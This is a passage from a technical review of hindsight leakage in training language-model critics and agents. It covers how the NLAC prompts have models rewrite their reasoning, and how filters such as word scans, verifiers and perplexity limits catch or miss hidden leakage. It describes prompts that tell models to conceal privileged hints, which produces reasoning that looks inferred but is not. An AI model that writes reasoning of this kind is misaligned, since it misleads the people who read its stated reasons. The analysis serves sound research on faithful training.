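A critic trained on reasoning that cites the outcome learns to write sentences like "the tool succeeded". In the training targets, that sentence was reliable evidence that the order had not shipped, because the writer had read the tool's reply. The critic has not read the reply, so the same sentence in its output is no evidence about the order, yet the rest of the evaluation depends on it. The real reply arrives only after the critic has finished, too late to correct the claim if it is wrong.

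Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion is less harmful when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. If the agent had already looked up the order and found that it hadn't shipped, a critic could infer the result, and the only error in "the tool succeeded" would be the past tense.

A teacher that sees the outcome can also be perfect at the task and still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to write a string of identical bits. A student that picks each bit at random has a 1 in 512 chance of succeeding with ten bits. The teacher looks at the last bit of the student's finished string and recommends that bit at every position, so a teacher that follows its own advice always succeeds. But the student has to predict the recommendation before it has written the last bit, when 0 and 1 are equally likely. On average, the teacher recommends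 each bit half the time, which matches what the student already does, so the training changes nothing.

NLAC differs from this case in one respect, because its critic trains on text that the informed model wrote. A student trained on the perfect teacher's own strings would learn to pick the first bit at random and then repeat it, which would solve the puzzle because either string is accepted. A critic that learns to guess in the same way also writes evaluations that are consistent with its guess, but an evaluation has to match the real reply. With the 70/30 odds, a sampled guess matches it $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ per cent of the time.

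Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts at maths problems partway and had the model finish them with and without help. Where the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time alone, 61 per cent with only the final answer in its prompt and 77 per cent with a full solution. Where the original attempt had succeeded, the full solution raised the rate only from 95 to 99 per cent. The help therefore mattered most where the model was going wrong without it. For a critic, the equivalent cases are actions with surprising results. The critic most needs to learn from these cases, but they are also where a writer who has read the reply can most easily skip the reasoning.

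### Acting on a guess as if it were a result

NLAC passes the critique to the refinement policy and prompts it to use the evaluation to decide whether the action was optimal and to fix any problems. Neither the prompt nor the critique's two fields require an estimate of how likely the predicted future is. A critique based on the tool succeeding gives the policy little reason to change the action, whereas one based on the tool failing will probably lead it to look up the order first.

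The agent then checks the order in 30 per cent of cases, chosen at random. This is never better than the best fixed policy, which is either always checking or never checking, depending on the penalties. Suppose a failed call carries a penalty of 10 and a check that prevents it carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty per conversation is 1 if the agent always checks, 3 if it never checks, and $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.4$ if it follows the sampled verdict. If the penalty for a failed call is only 2, the agent should never check, for an average penalty of 0.6, compared with 0.72 under the sampled verdict. A critique that gave the 30 per cent chance of failure would support the choice with the lower average penalty in both cases.

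The policy imitates the refined actions from the state alone, so the averaging happens again. It learns to make the call immediately in about 70 per cent of cases and to look up the order in the rest, but it cannot distinguish the two kinds of case.

Weihs and colleagues give an example in which this kind of averaging fails badly. An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must work out by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. A teacher who knows which door gives 2 always picks it. The student doesn't know, so it imitates the teacher by picking one of those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It never learns to work out the code and earn 1, because the teacher never needed to.

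A critic's training targets can have the same gap between what their writer knows and what the critic knows. Looking up an order helps someone who doesn't know whether it has shipped, but a writer who has just read that the change went through doesn't need the look-up and may well approve the change without it. Across many conversations, 70 per cent of the targets would then approve a risky call because it happened to work. The critic could learn to undervalue the questions and searches that an agent needs because it can't know the outcome in advance.

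### Sampling one future is part of the design

NLAC's prompt asks the critic for "one possible scenario", and Hong and colleagues chose the direction of the divergence in the critic's loss so that its predictions would cover the full range of futures. On this view, a critic that predicts success in 70 per cent of samples and failure in 30 per cent is working as intended, and the averaging result would describe a well-calibrated forecaster.

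This is right about the predictions. Robert and Qader say that with the divergence reversed, a student tends to settle on one of the teacher's patterns instead of covering them all. Such a critic might always predict success and never mention the error. Specific failures are also useful to the refinement policy. "The tool may refuse because the order has shipped" gives it a reason to do a look-up, which a bare 70 per cent does not. Even the flat "will fail" in the critique of Sofia's order reads as one scenario among several, because it appears under the heading "Future".

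Reasoning that cites the outcome goes wrong when it presents a sampled future as something observed. The wording "In one possible future, the tool refuses" lets the evaluator weigh other futures. If the critique instead reads "The tool refused", whatever uses it will treat a 30 per cent possibility as a fact.

The Brier score puts a number on the cost. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A critic that states 70 per cent has an expected score of

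$$0.7\,(1-0.7)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.$$

A critic that samples a future and holds it as certain states either 1 or 0. It scores 0 when the sample matches the real result and 1 when it doesn't. The sample and the result are independent once the state and the action are fixed, so the expected score is the chance of a mismatch:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

| What the critic states about the call | Expected Brier score |
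|---|---|
| 70 per cent chance of success | 0.21 |
| 50 per cent chance, whatever the action | 0.25 |
| Certain success, every time | 0.30 |
| One sampled future, held as certain | 0.42 |

For any probability $p$, the sampled certainty has an expected squared error of $2p(1-p)$, twice the $p(1-p)$ from forecasting $p$ itself. In this example, it does worse than always answering 50 per cent.

Drawing more futures helps. If the evaluator receives $k$ of them and outputs the share that succeed, the expected score is $p(1-p)(1 + 1/k)$. With $k=1$ this is the 0.42 above. It takes six futures to beat a constant 50 per cent in this example, and with ten the score is 0.23. NLAC's evaluator receives only one future, so it can't calculate a success rate and has to rely on the critic's reasoning to estimate the odds. Even a prediction that doesn't cite the outcome would therefore incur the same penalty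 if the evaluator treated it as certain, and citing the future as an observation makes that mistake almost unavoidable.

Hong and colleagues tested how well NLAC's critic forecasts by having a separate model turn each critique into a probability of success, then comparing these probabilities with the real scores of 100 held-out conversations. They report explained variance, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. On retail tasks the trained critic scored 0.33, an untrained one 0.18 and a scalar critic trained on the same conversations 0.41. On airline tasks the figures were 0.26, 0.14 and 0.28. If every action had the same 70 per cent chance of success, a critic that treated one sampled future as certain would score $1 - 0.42/0.21 = -1$, so the real critiques do contain information about which conversations will go well. But this critic was based on QwQ-32B,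 for which the recipe includes corrected thinking. Hong and colleagues report no critic trained on uncorrected thinking, so it is unknown how much the leaks would have reduced the critic's accuracy.

### Extra information that a critic may have

Developers can safely give a critic extra information only if the critic also has it whenever it makes the judgements that training relies on. A critic that helps to train a policy and is then discarded can read the answer key throughout, because it will never have to work without one. For a customer-service agent, the answer key would be the correct final entries in the shop's database. The reply to an action does not meet this condition. In the policy's loss as Hong and colleagues write it, the critic judges an action freshly sampled from the current policy, and nobody has carried out that action, so there is no reply.

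Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, add a second condition for scalar critics. Many reinforcement-learning methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, $R - V$, where $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the critic's estimate. Subtracting $V$ reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, because for a fixed state

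$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A $V$ that is the same for every action multiplies this sum and vanishes with it. If the critic's extra information $\mathcal{I}$ gives away which action the policy took, $V$ varies with the action and the cancellation fails. Manvi and colleagues therefore require

$$\mathcal{I} \perp a_t \mid s_t,$$

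meaning that once the state is fixed, the extra information must be independent of the action. An answer key passes, since it existed before the policy did anything. So do other attempts at the same problem. The rest of the current attempt fails, and so does its reward.

The worst case is a critic that is given both the attempt and its reward. Its best estimate of the reward is the reward itself, so $V = R$ and the advantage is zero at every token. The policy therefore learns nothing from the critic, even though the critic's estimates are exactly right. To test this, Manvi and colleagues trained three critics that differed only in the extra information they were given, then measured how closely each critic's token-by-token estimates on new data tracked those of the team's own method.

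| Extra information in the critic's input | Training loss | Held-out correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.569 |
| The correct answer | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| The attempt itself and its reward | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last critic has the lowest loss and the least useful output. Its zero correlation is what one would expect from an estimate that stays constant through an attempt, since it has no variation to correlate with anything. Manvi and colleagues say that all three critics had identical targets, which is puzzling because a constant estimate can reach zero loss only if the targets are also constant within each attempt, and token-level value estimates normally aren't. The correlations of 0.569 and 0.704 measure agreement with Manvi and colleagues' own critic rather than accuracy.

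In a separate test that gives a better idea of accuracy, Manvi and colleagues estimated the true chance of success at nine points in each of 16 attempts by finishing the attempt eight more times from each point. Their critic reads up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards. Without extra information, the critic's squared error was 0.17 in the first third of an attempt, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 at the end. With the other attempts in its input, the errors were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. In the tool-call example, the critic would see ten similar calls, seven of which had worked, and could state 70 per cent without any hint of the current call's outcome.

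The better estimates also helped the policy, but only when training relied on them completely. When PPO took its advantages entirely from changes in the critic's estimates, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 29.3 per cent with the informed critic and 11.5 per cent with an ordinary one, compared with 19.0 per cent for GRPO. When PPO relied mainly on the final rewards, the informed critic made no real difference (16.6 against 17.3 per cent). These results all come from one 1.7-billion-parameter model working on maths, with a critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained.

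An answer key can cause problems even though it passes both tests. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) gave a scalar critic the reference answer but kept it from the policy. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. Compared with an uninformed critic, the informed critic predicted rewards better, and the policy's training reward rose faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked and began to fall earlier, which they attribute to overfitting. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, the answer sped up training and improved AIME results. Official solutions helped modestly, even though only 7,300 of the problems had them.

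In a third experiment, a judge graded open-ended answers against a rubric that the critic was also given. The critic predicted the grades more accurately, but the policy did not improve, so better predictions don't always lead to a better policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the extra accuracy to matter.

A critic that scores actions after the fact can use even the outcome itself. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the outcome of a successful attempt to the model's prompt and measures how probable each of the agent's actions becomes. Actions that score above the attempt's average get more credit and the others get less. The resulting weight multiplies the reward instead of being subtracted from it, so the cancellation that Manvi and colleagues protect does not apply. With a 7-billion-parameter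 model, the success rate rose from 66.1 per cent under GRPO to 73.8 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6 to 91.4 on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The critic always has the outcome when it scores an action, and it writes no explanation for another model to imitate.

The critics in these experiments output numbers, and any leakage is in their input. A critic with the reward in its input can copy it, so its loss falls to zero and its estimates become useless. NLAC's leakage is in the target text, which cites a reply that the critic's input lacks. The critic has nothing to copy, so it makes up the reply, and its loss stays above a floor. Developers can fix leaky inputs by removing the outcome, but NLAC's critic never had the outcome in its input, so the target text has to change.

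## Rewriting the thinking so that it infers the outcome

Hong and colleagues have the model that wrote the target text rewrite its thinking so that the outcome appears to be inferred from the conversation. The critic trains on the new version, so the reasoning it learns to imitate doesn't cite a reply the critic never received. The quality of that reasoning depends on the rewrite, and the prompt allows both good and bad rewrites.

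### How NLAC corrects the critic's target

After the model has finished a target, with its thinking and both fields, Hong and colleagues add another prompt to the same conversation. The conversation already contains the agent's action, the reply, the predicted continuation and the evaluation. The prompt opens with a warning that the thinking "likely referenced" the reply, the future or the final score. No earlier step checks whether it did, so thinking without leaks is rewritten too.

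The model must infer future events and the score instead of citing them. Where the thinking states that an event will happen or that the score is 0, the model should "say that you believe it will happen". The new version should resemble the old one in style and explain how the model "might be able to infer future events" from what it had observed up to the action.

The model writes the new thinking between two tags, and a program replaces the original thinking with that text. The "Future" and "Optimality" fields stay the same. The prompt is inconsistent about them, because it includes a reminder that the evaluation should follow the thinking and then an instruction to write nothing after the closing tag. This doesn't affect the target, because the program discards everything outside the tags, including any new evaluation and anything a reasoning model thinks before it starts the rewrite.

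### Three rewrites of one passage

The invented thinking about Sofia's order openly leaked that the tool returned the updated order, that it refused her next change and that the final score was 0. Hong and colleagues print their prompts but no thinking from before or after a correction, so the rewrites below are invented as well. The simplest one changes only the verbs:

> I believe the tool will return the updated order. I believe she will then ask for another change and the tool will refuse. I believe the final score will be 0, so this call must be the mistake.

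The passage no longer leaks the outcome openly, and its claims about the result are now clearly forecasts, but it gives no reason for any of them. A critic that imitates it learns to start from a belief about the result instead of a claim to have seen it. The last sentence still argues backwards from the score to the action, which was already weak reasoning with a real score and is worthless now that the score is a guess.

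A better rewrite uses the shop's rule:

> Sofia asked for a couple of exchanges, and the agent is about to submit only one. The rules allow only one item change per order. If her other item is in the same order, this call will go through but the next one will fail. She hasn't said which order the other item is in, so the agent should ask before it changes anything.

A critic could write all of this from the state and the action. The verdict is also right, and it doesn't depend on predicting that Sofia will make a second request for this order. The advice would still be good if her other item turned out to be in a different order.

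It is also possible to make up a reason that fits the result:

> Sofia agreed to the vacuum cleaner at once and gave her payment details without further questions. Customers who answer like that usually have another item from the same order in mind, so she will probably ask for a second change and the tool will refuse it.

The first sentence is true, but nothing in the conversation or the rules supports the second. If Sofia had made no further request, her quick reply could have explained that equally well, as a sign that she was satisfied. A reason that fits both results doesn't help to predict either. *Recon* (2026), which deals with models that infer why users act as they do, describes the same weakness in explanations written afterwards, which can be consistent with what a user did and still not explain why the user didn't do something else. A critic that imitates the passage would learn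 a false rule about customers. A developer would also find this error harder to spot than the changed verbs, because the passage looks like an argument from evidence.

The correction prompt permits all three rewrites. The first follows the prompt's only worked example exactly, as well as the instruction to "simply remove" references to the future and the score as established facts. It also changes the fewest words, so it best fits the instruction to stay close to the original style. It leaves out the requested reasoning from earlier observations, but no later step would reject it for that. The second rewrite meets every requirement. So does the third, because explaining how one "might be able to" infer an event requires only a possible line of reasoning, not a sound one.

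### The rewriter has still seen the outcome

The reply and the evaluation remain in the model's context during rewriting, so they can still influence the rewrite. Even the good rewrite above goes straight to the second exchange and skips the item numbers and the payment method. That choice of what to examine may be hidden leakage, which an instruction about wording doesn't prevent.

The request to keep the original style may make this worse. Kim and colleagues, who measured the loss of doubt in mathematical reasoning, warn that the missing expressions of doubt may include useful signals as well as padding. If the same loss occurs when a model evaluates an action, the original thinking already contains too little doubt, and a rewrite that keeps its style will too. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which studies reasoning written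 backwards from a known answer, cautions that even a text's length can reveal information about the answer.

A stricter prompt can rule out the changed-verbs rewrite. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a model receives the record of a successful attempt and writes the plan an agent might have had beforehand. Under the heading "NO SPOILERS", the prompt requires abstract placeholders such as "expect to find a candidate name" in place of the names the agent later found. For Sofia's order, the equivalent would be "expect to learn whether the tool accepts the change", which doesn't state the result. The plan still follows the path that worked, though, so the choice of steps depends on hindsight. Placeholders are also less suitable for a critic, which has to predict whether the action will succeed.

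### Correcting the policy's thinking

Hong and colleagues correct the refinement policy's output in a similar way before the policy imitates it. They tell the model that its thinking probably relied on the previous action and its evaluation, and ask for new thinking that justifies the revised action "as if the revised action were your first attempt". Where the original thinking cited the critique, the model should write that it believes taking the earlier action would lead to such an evaluation. As before, a program then swaps in the new thinking and leaves the revised action unchanged.

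For Sofia's order, the result might be:

> Sofia has agreed to the vacuum cleaner and given a payment method. But she asked for a couple of exchanges, and if I change the order now, a second change would fail. I'll first ask whether she wants to change anything else.

This correction is easier to make honestly than the critic's. The critic wrote its critique from the state and the action, without seeing the reply. The policy has the same state and can consider the same action as an option, so it could have made the forecast itself. Considering and rejecting an action is also a normal way to reason, and the policy can do it in a real conversation.

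The wording of the prompt causes two problems. If the model takes "you believe the following evaluation would happen" literally, the evaluation stays in the policy's thinking, although nobody will evaluate the agent when it serves real customers. The example above avoids this by predicting what the tool would do. The prompt also requires the model to justify the action from "just the last observed tool or customer response". Sofia's last message contained only her agreement and her payment details. Her request for a couple of exchanges came at the start of the conversation, and the once-only rule is in the task description. A model that followed this instruction literally would have to leave out both of the real reasons for asking her, and would probably make up another.

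Sometimes no rewriting should be necessary. If the critique approves of the original action, the refinement policy may copy that action. The thinking the policy wrote when it first chose the action can't refer to the critique, which didn't exist yet, so developers could use that thinking as the target.

### When the outcome is a matter of chance

A rule can justify predicting that a second change would fail, but there is no such rule when the result depends on a fact that the conversation doesn't reveal. In the earlier example of an order that may have shipped, the tool makes the change 70 per cent of the time. A model that follows the prompt's worked example writes "I believe the tool will succeed" after a success and "I believe the tool will fail" after an error.

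The averaging result applies to these sentences as it did to "the tool succeeded" and "the tool failed", so the trained critic still samples one belief or the other and never outputs the odds.

The new wording does reduce the damage if readers take "I believe" as less than certain. A sampled belief matches the real reply 58 per cent of the time. If a reader gives every such belief the same confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is

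$$0.58\,(1-c)^2 + 0.42\,c^2.$$

With $c = 1$, this equals the 0.42 from treating a guess as certain. It falls to 0.29 at $c = 0.8$ and reaches its minimum, 0.244, at $c = 0.58$. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent, and worse than the 0.21 from stating the true odds.

NLAC also trains slightly more often on steps where nobody could have predicted the reply. Many actions in a failed conversation are good, so Hong and colleagues sample stored steps in proportion to the critic's loss raised to the power 0.1, on the theory that a high loss indicates a likely mistake by the agent. But the loss is also high when the reply was unpredictable. The effect is small, since a step with ten times the loss of another is sampled about 1.26 times as often.

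An honest rewrite would describe the uncertainty: "Nothing here shows whether the order has shipped. It probably hasn't, but looking it up first would settle the question." But the correction doesn't change the evaluation that follows the thinking. In 70 per cent of the targets, that evaluation would predict a successful change and approve the call without a look-up, which contradicts the rewritten thinking. To make them agree, the model would have to give a reason why this particular order hadn't shipped, and the conversation contains none. So for chance events, a model that can change only the thinking will produce either reasoning that doesn't lead to the verdict or reasoning that relies on an invented reason.

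There is still a good argument for leaving the evaluation unchanged, because its fields are the proper place for the outcome to serve as the correct answer. If the model replaced the real result with its own estimate of the odds, the critic would learn that estimate, however wrong, and lose the evidence of how often such calls succeed. With thinking that doesn't assume the outcome and unchanged fields, the critic can reason first and then assign a probability of 0.7 to a "Future" that describes success. The critic still guesses, but only after reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the odds. The drawback is that a critique may contradict the thinking before it, and a critic trained on many such contradictions may learn to give its reasoning less weight.

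In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues had a strong model read whole successful attempts at search, command-line and programming tasks. For each action, the model wrote strictly forward-looking reasoning, followed by a label: critical, exploratory or noisy (unproductive). A smaller model learned to produce the reasoning and the label from what the agent had seen before acting. For the final stage of training, a separate check tested first whether the label was correct, then whether the reasoning supported it using only facts available at the time. Typical reasons for rejection were that the reasoning was generic or presented later facts as known.

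The labels are also less sensitive to chance than NLAC's "Future" field because they don't depend on the exact reply. Looking up an order can count as exploratory whether or not the order has shipped, since either answer resolves the uncertainty. But Sun and colleagues point out that each label describes one continuation that actually happened, not the action's value across all possible futures.

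Sun and colleagues' trained model labelled 72.5 per cent of 3,000 test decisions correctly without seeing what followed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the much larger model that had written the labels with hindsight, got 60.8 per cent right when it couldn't see what followed either. Training on targets written with hindsight can therefore produce a useful critic. Some of the advantage may come from learning DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labelling patterns, since that model also supplied the test labels. Sun and colleagues never trained a version without the rule against leaks, so it is unclear how much that rule contributed.

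### Extra generations and lost instructions

Correcting the thinking takes a lot of extra computation. To produce a target for the critic, NLAC's model writes a predicted continuation, an evaluation and then the corrected thinking. To produce one for the policy, it writes an action, a critique, a refined action and another correction. Each pair of targets therefore takes seven generations, 40 per cent more than the five needed without the corrections. The amount of text could grow by more than that, because each correction reproduces an entire chain of thought and a reasoning model generates further reasoning before it writes one.

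Hong and colleagues allowed responses of up to 24,576 tokens but prompts of only 8,192. If those limits also apply to the correction, a long chain of thought would not fit in the prompt used to rewrite it.

A more serious weakness is that the model is never trained to make corrections. It relies on general instruction-following, which degrades late in a run. Hong and colleagues don't report how the quality of the corrections changes over the run, and it could decline well before the score collapses.

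If the model omits the tags, the failure would be obvious because the program finds nothing to extract. Other failures could go unnoticed. For example, if the model copied its original thinking between the tags with every leak intact, the program would accept the copy and the critic would train on it. The same model also learns, as a critic, to write evaluations that don't cite the reply, and this habit might carry over when it writes targets, leaving less to correct.

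The penalties that Hong and colleagues tried against forgetting cover the correction only indirectly, if at all. The first keeps the backup close to what the original model would have written:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}_L M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}_L M_{\text{init}}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $M_{\text{init}}$ is the model before training. The second does the same for the refinement policy. If the backup's output includes the corrected thinking, the first penalty helps to preserve the correction too, but the formula doesn't settle this. A simpler safeguard would be to have a frozen copy of the original model write the corrections, at the price of keeping a second model in memory. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem in this way, since the model that writes their reasoning is not the one they train.

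### No test of the correction by itself

Hong and colleagues do not compare training with and without the correction, so their results don't show whether it contributed to NLAC's benchmark gains. Their ablations remove the learned critic or the refinement step. The third version of their paper, dated 2 November 2026, keeps both correction prompts and adds no such comparison.

NLAC's clearest gain was with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the retail tasks, and it probably didn't involve the correction. Hong and colleagues describe the correction as a step for reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isn't one. QwQ-32B does need the step, and its gains over PPO were smaller. The smaller gains aren't evidence against the correction, because QwQ-32B might have done even worse without it.

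A direct test would train three versions of QwQ-32B on the same stored steps, one with the original thinking, one with the corrected thinking and one with the thinking removed from the targets. It would then measure how well each critic forecasts new conversations and how often it claims to have seen a reply. The version without thinking is needed because corrected thinking could be better than leaked thinking and still be worse than none. Outsiders can't easily run this test because Hong and colleagues haven't released their code, although they plan to. Training also took them up to 48 hours on 64 GPUs per benchmark, so a single run could take about 3,000 GPU-hours.

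Later language critics are trained differently, so comparing them with NLAC's critic is a poor substitute for this test. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* trains the critic together with the actor, on the grounds that a separately trained critic can write feedback that is correct but doesn't help. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the critic reads the current state, writes advice without hindsight and learns from how the agent's attempt turns out, while the agent stays fixed. If either critic outperformed NLAC's, the difference could be due to either the training signal or the quality of NLAC's corrected thinking.

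The question is open in related work too. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) has a model work out the idea behind a known solution, then trains it to produce such ideas from the problem alone. When the model writes an idea, the only protection against hindsight bias is an instruction in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that ideas found in hindsight may not be suitable targets for a model that has to work without it. Where a program can check solutions, the model also writes several ideas and tries to solve the problem with each, and the scores show which ideas help. Developers could test NLAC's rewrites in a similar way, by giving the corrected thinking to a model that hasn't seen the outcome and measuring whether its forecasts improve. They would first have to remove any stated belief about the result, or the model could copy it.

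## Filtering out reasoning that depends on the outcome

Developers can also leave the thinking as the model wrote it, check whether it depends on the outcome, and discard the training targets where it does. NLAC has no such check. The filters described here come from methods that train models to solve problems or act as agents, not critics to predict outcomes, so their results apply only partly to NLAC.

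### Checking only the final answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own reasoning, using questions that come with correct answers but no explanations. The model attempts each question, and its reasoning goes into the training set if it ends in the correct answer. This teaches the model nothing about the questions it gets wrong, so it tries those again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. If the second attempt ends in the correct answer, its reasoning also goes into the training set, paired with the original question without the hint.

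The filter compares the final answer with the correct one and keeps the reasoning if they match. This is a fair test when the model has no hint, because poor reasoning often leads to a wrong answer, but a model given the hint can pass by copying it. The sample explanation for the grapes question is that a grocery cart "makes the most sense for holding grocery items", which does little more than restate the answer.

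STaR still worked well. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The hinted reasoning also sped up learning in arithmetic. But these questions have fixed answers that a model can usually work out from the question, so sound reasoning exists even when the model doesn't find it. A tool's reply may depend on something that can't be inferred from the conversation.

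The same test, applied to NLAC, would compare the "Future" field with the tool's real reply. The writer has to include that reply in the field, so almost every target would pass, even if its thinking began with "The tool returned the updated order".

### Searching for forbidden words

A word filter at least checks the reasoning. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to hard questions. When a question was too hard for the model, the researchers added the answer to the prompt. For one geometry problem, the hint gives the answer as 20 and continues, "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer." The prompt forbids any mention of the hint, and a program drops every response that contains the word "hint".

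This test takes very little compute, but it misses most leaks, such as "since the answer is 20." It also rejects harmless responses, such as one that says "the symmetry gives us a hint." In NLAC, banning the phrase "the tool returned" would remove harmless references to earlier tool calls as well as leaks.

The prompt may also turn open leakage into hidden leakage. It instructs the model to write that something "does not feel right", try again and reason towards the hinted answer, without saying that the hint points to a different answer. The doubt comes from the hint, but the text doesn't mention this. A model that imitates such text can learn to express doubt, but it can't learn from the text when doubt is justified.

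Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, scanned for phrases instead of a single word. They had a large model complete multi-step computer tasks, sometimes with a hidden reference solution in its prompt, and trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the records. A program rejected any record whose text referred to the hidden solution. Before training, they replaced the original prompt with the one the agent would have in use. A later audit found no matches in the finished training sets, but such an audit can't detect a solution that influenced the text without being mentioned.

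They then compared training sets that kept different amounts of the large model's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of 500 test runs in which each trained agent succeeded within 20 rounds.

| Reasoning kept for training | Large model had the hidden solution | Large model had no solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| Short rewrite | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| Original, in full | 65.2 | 73.2 |

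The agent did much better with reasoning that was written with the hidden solution and then filtered than with no reasoning (65.2 against 51.4 per cent). Reasoning written without the solution was better still. Normann and colleagues think the agent benefits from examples of exploring and recovering from mistakes, which a model has less need to do when it has the solution. The gain from filtered reasoning suggests that a critic may also benefit from imitating reasoning that has been imperfectly filtered.

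However, the two columns differ in more than access to the solution, because the large model ran with its thinking mode off when it had the solution and on when it didn't. Keeping the original reasoning added about 400 tokens to the average record in the first case and about 1,400 in the second. The agent may therefore have done better in the second case because it had more reasoning to learn from. The columns also differ by five points in the row without reasoning, so part of the difference probably comes from the actions.

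### Accepting only what the conversation supports

A more demanding filter checks whether the visible conversation justifies what the model wrote. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses one in RTI, a method for training policies. RTI builds on GRPO, with the agent attempting each task eight times. If all eight attempts fail, they have the same score, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. RTI then runs another attempt and corrects the agent's mistakes along the way, using privileged information such as the list of actions the task requires.

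The policy model fills every role, using three different prompts. As the validator, it reads the conversation, the agent's draft of the next step and the privileged information, then decides whether the draft would derail the attempt. It should let through steps that are clumsy but recoverable. For a harmful step, it returns a diagnosis and a suggestion. As the corrector, it rewrites the step in the style of the draft, changing as little as possible. The corrector's prompt also includes the privileged information, with an instruction never to mention it.

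The verifier accepts a corrected step only if the user's question, the list of tools and the conversation so far are enough to justify it. In customer-service tasks, it rejects a step that mentions hidden material, contains a made-up tool result, gives a tool the wrong arguments or is not a sensible improvement on the draft. The agent then continues with its original draft. If the attempt eventually succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures in the training data.

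In one example, a customer in France can't send picture messages, and the agent tries to reset the phone's settings itself, although only the customer can do that. For comparison, Chen and colleagues removed the corrector's instruction to conceal privileged information. The corrected step rightly asked the customer to reset the phone, but addressed him as John, although he had never given his name. Its reasoning also cited an internal line number and 15.1 GB of data use. The verifier rejected the step because nothing in the visible conversation supported these details. A scan for words such as "hint" or "reference solution" would not have flagged it.

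However, the verifier's prompt for customer service has a gap. It includes the evaluation criteria and requires tool arguments to match any values that the criteria specify. Suppose, to adapt Sofia's case, that the criteria include the exchange of a lamp she hasn't mentioned yet. A corrected tool call that adds the lamp would match the criteria, contradict nothing she has said and mention no hidden material. The verifier could still reject the call as unreasonable, but none of its listed grounds for rejection covers using information the customer hasn't given yet. A separate prompt for route-planning tasks handles this better by leaving out the reference answer and instructing the verifier to reject any key fact or tool argument that comes from neither the question nor the conversation.

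A verifier for NLAC would read the state, the action and the critic's thinking. It should reject "the tool returned the updated order", and probably also "her other item is certainly in the same order", because Sofia never said it was. Such a filter can catch some hidden leakage by rejecting certainty that the conversation doesn't support. The rule against claiming tool results that never occurred would need an exception for forecasts. Thinking would still pass if every claim in it had support, even if knowledge of the outcome had determined which evidence the critic discusses.

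### A limit on how surprising the text can be

RTI has a second filter, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. After the verifier accepts a step, a program removes the privileged information from the prompt and calculates how likely the policy would have been to write the step from the visible history $h$ alone. For a step $u$ of $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(u_t \mid h, u_{<t})\right).$$

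RTI rejects any step with a perplexity above 5. At a perplexity of 5, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice between five equally likely tokens. Chen and colleagues tested several limits in route-planning experiments and found that a limit of 3 discarded too many useful corrections, while a limit of 20 made training unstable.

The limit is mainly meant to keep training stable, because text that is very unlikely under the policy produces erratic updates. The calculation is also relevant to leakage, because if a step depends on information missing from the history, the policy should assign a low probability to at least part of that step.

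The weakness of this test is that it averages over all the tokens. In an invented example, a step has 100 tokens, of which 99 are routine and have a probability of 0.9 each. The remaining token gives away the outcome, and the policy assigns it a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{99 \times 0.105 + 13.8}{100}\right) \approx 1.27,$$

far below the limit. One leaked word can thus hide in a long, ordinary passage. For an outcome with only two likely values, such as "succeeded" or "failed", even the leaked word isn't very surprising. In the example of the order that may have shipped, "failed" has a probability of 0.3, which no perplexity limit would notice.

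Looking at individual tokens would be more sensitive. RTI already calculates how much more likely each token is under the correction prompt than under the ordinary one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(u_t \mid h, \text{correction prompt}, u_{<t})}{\pi(u_t \mid h, u_{<t})}.$$

A high ratio marks a token that depends on the additional information. Chen and colleagues give such tokens up to 20 per cent more weight in training, because they often contain the correction. In one visualisation, the tokens with the highest weights include "Instead", where the agent changes its plan. But a leaked name would also have a high ratio, so this weighting is only safe after the verifier has filtered out leaks. For a critic, developers could use the same ratio to find suspicious sentences, by comparing each token's probability with and without the tool's reply in the prompt.

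### What happens without the checks

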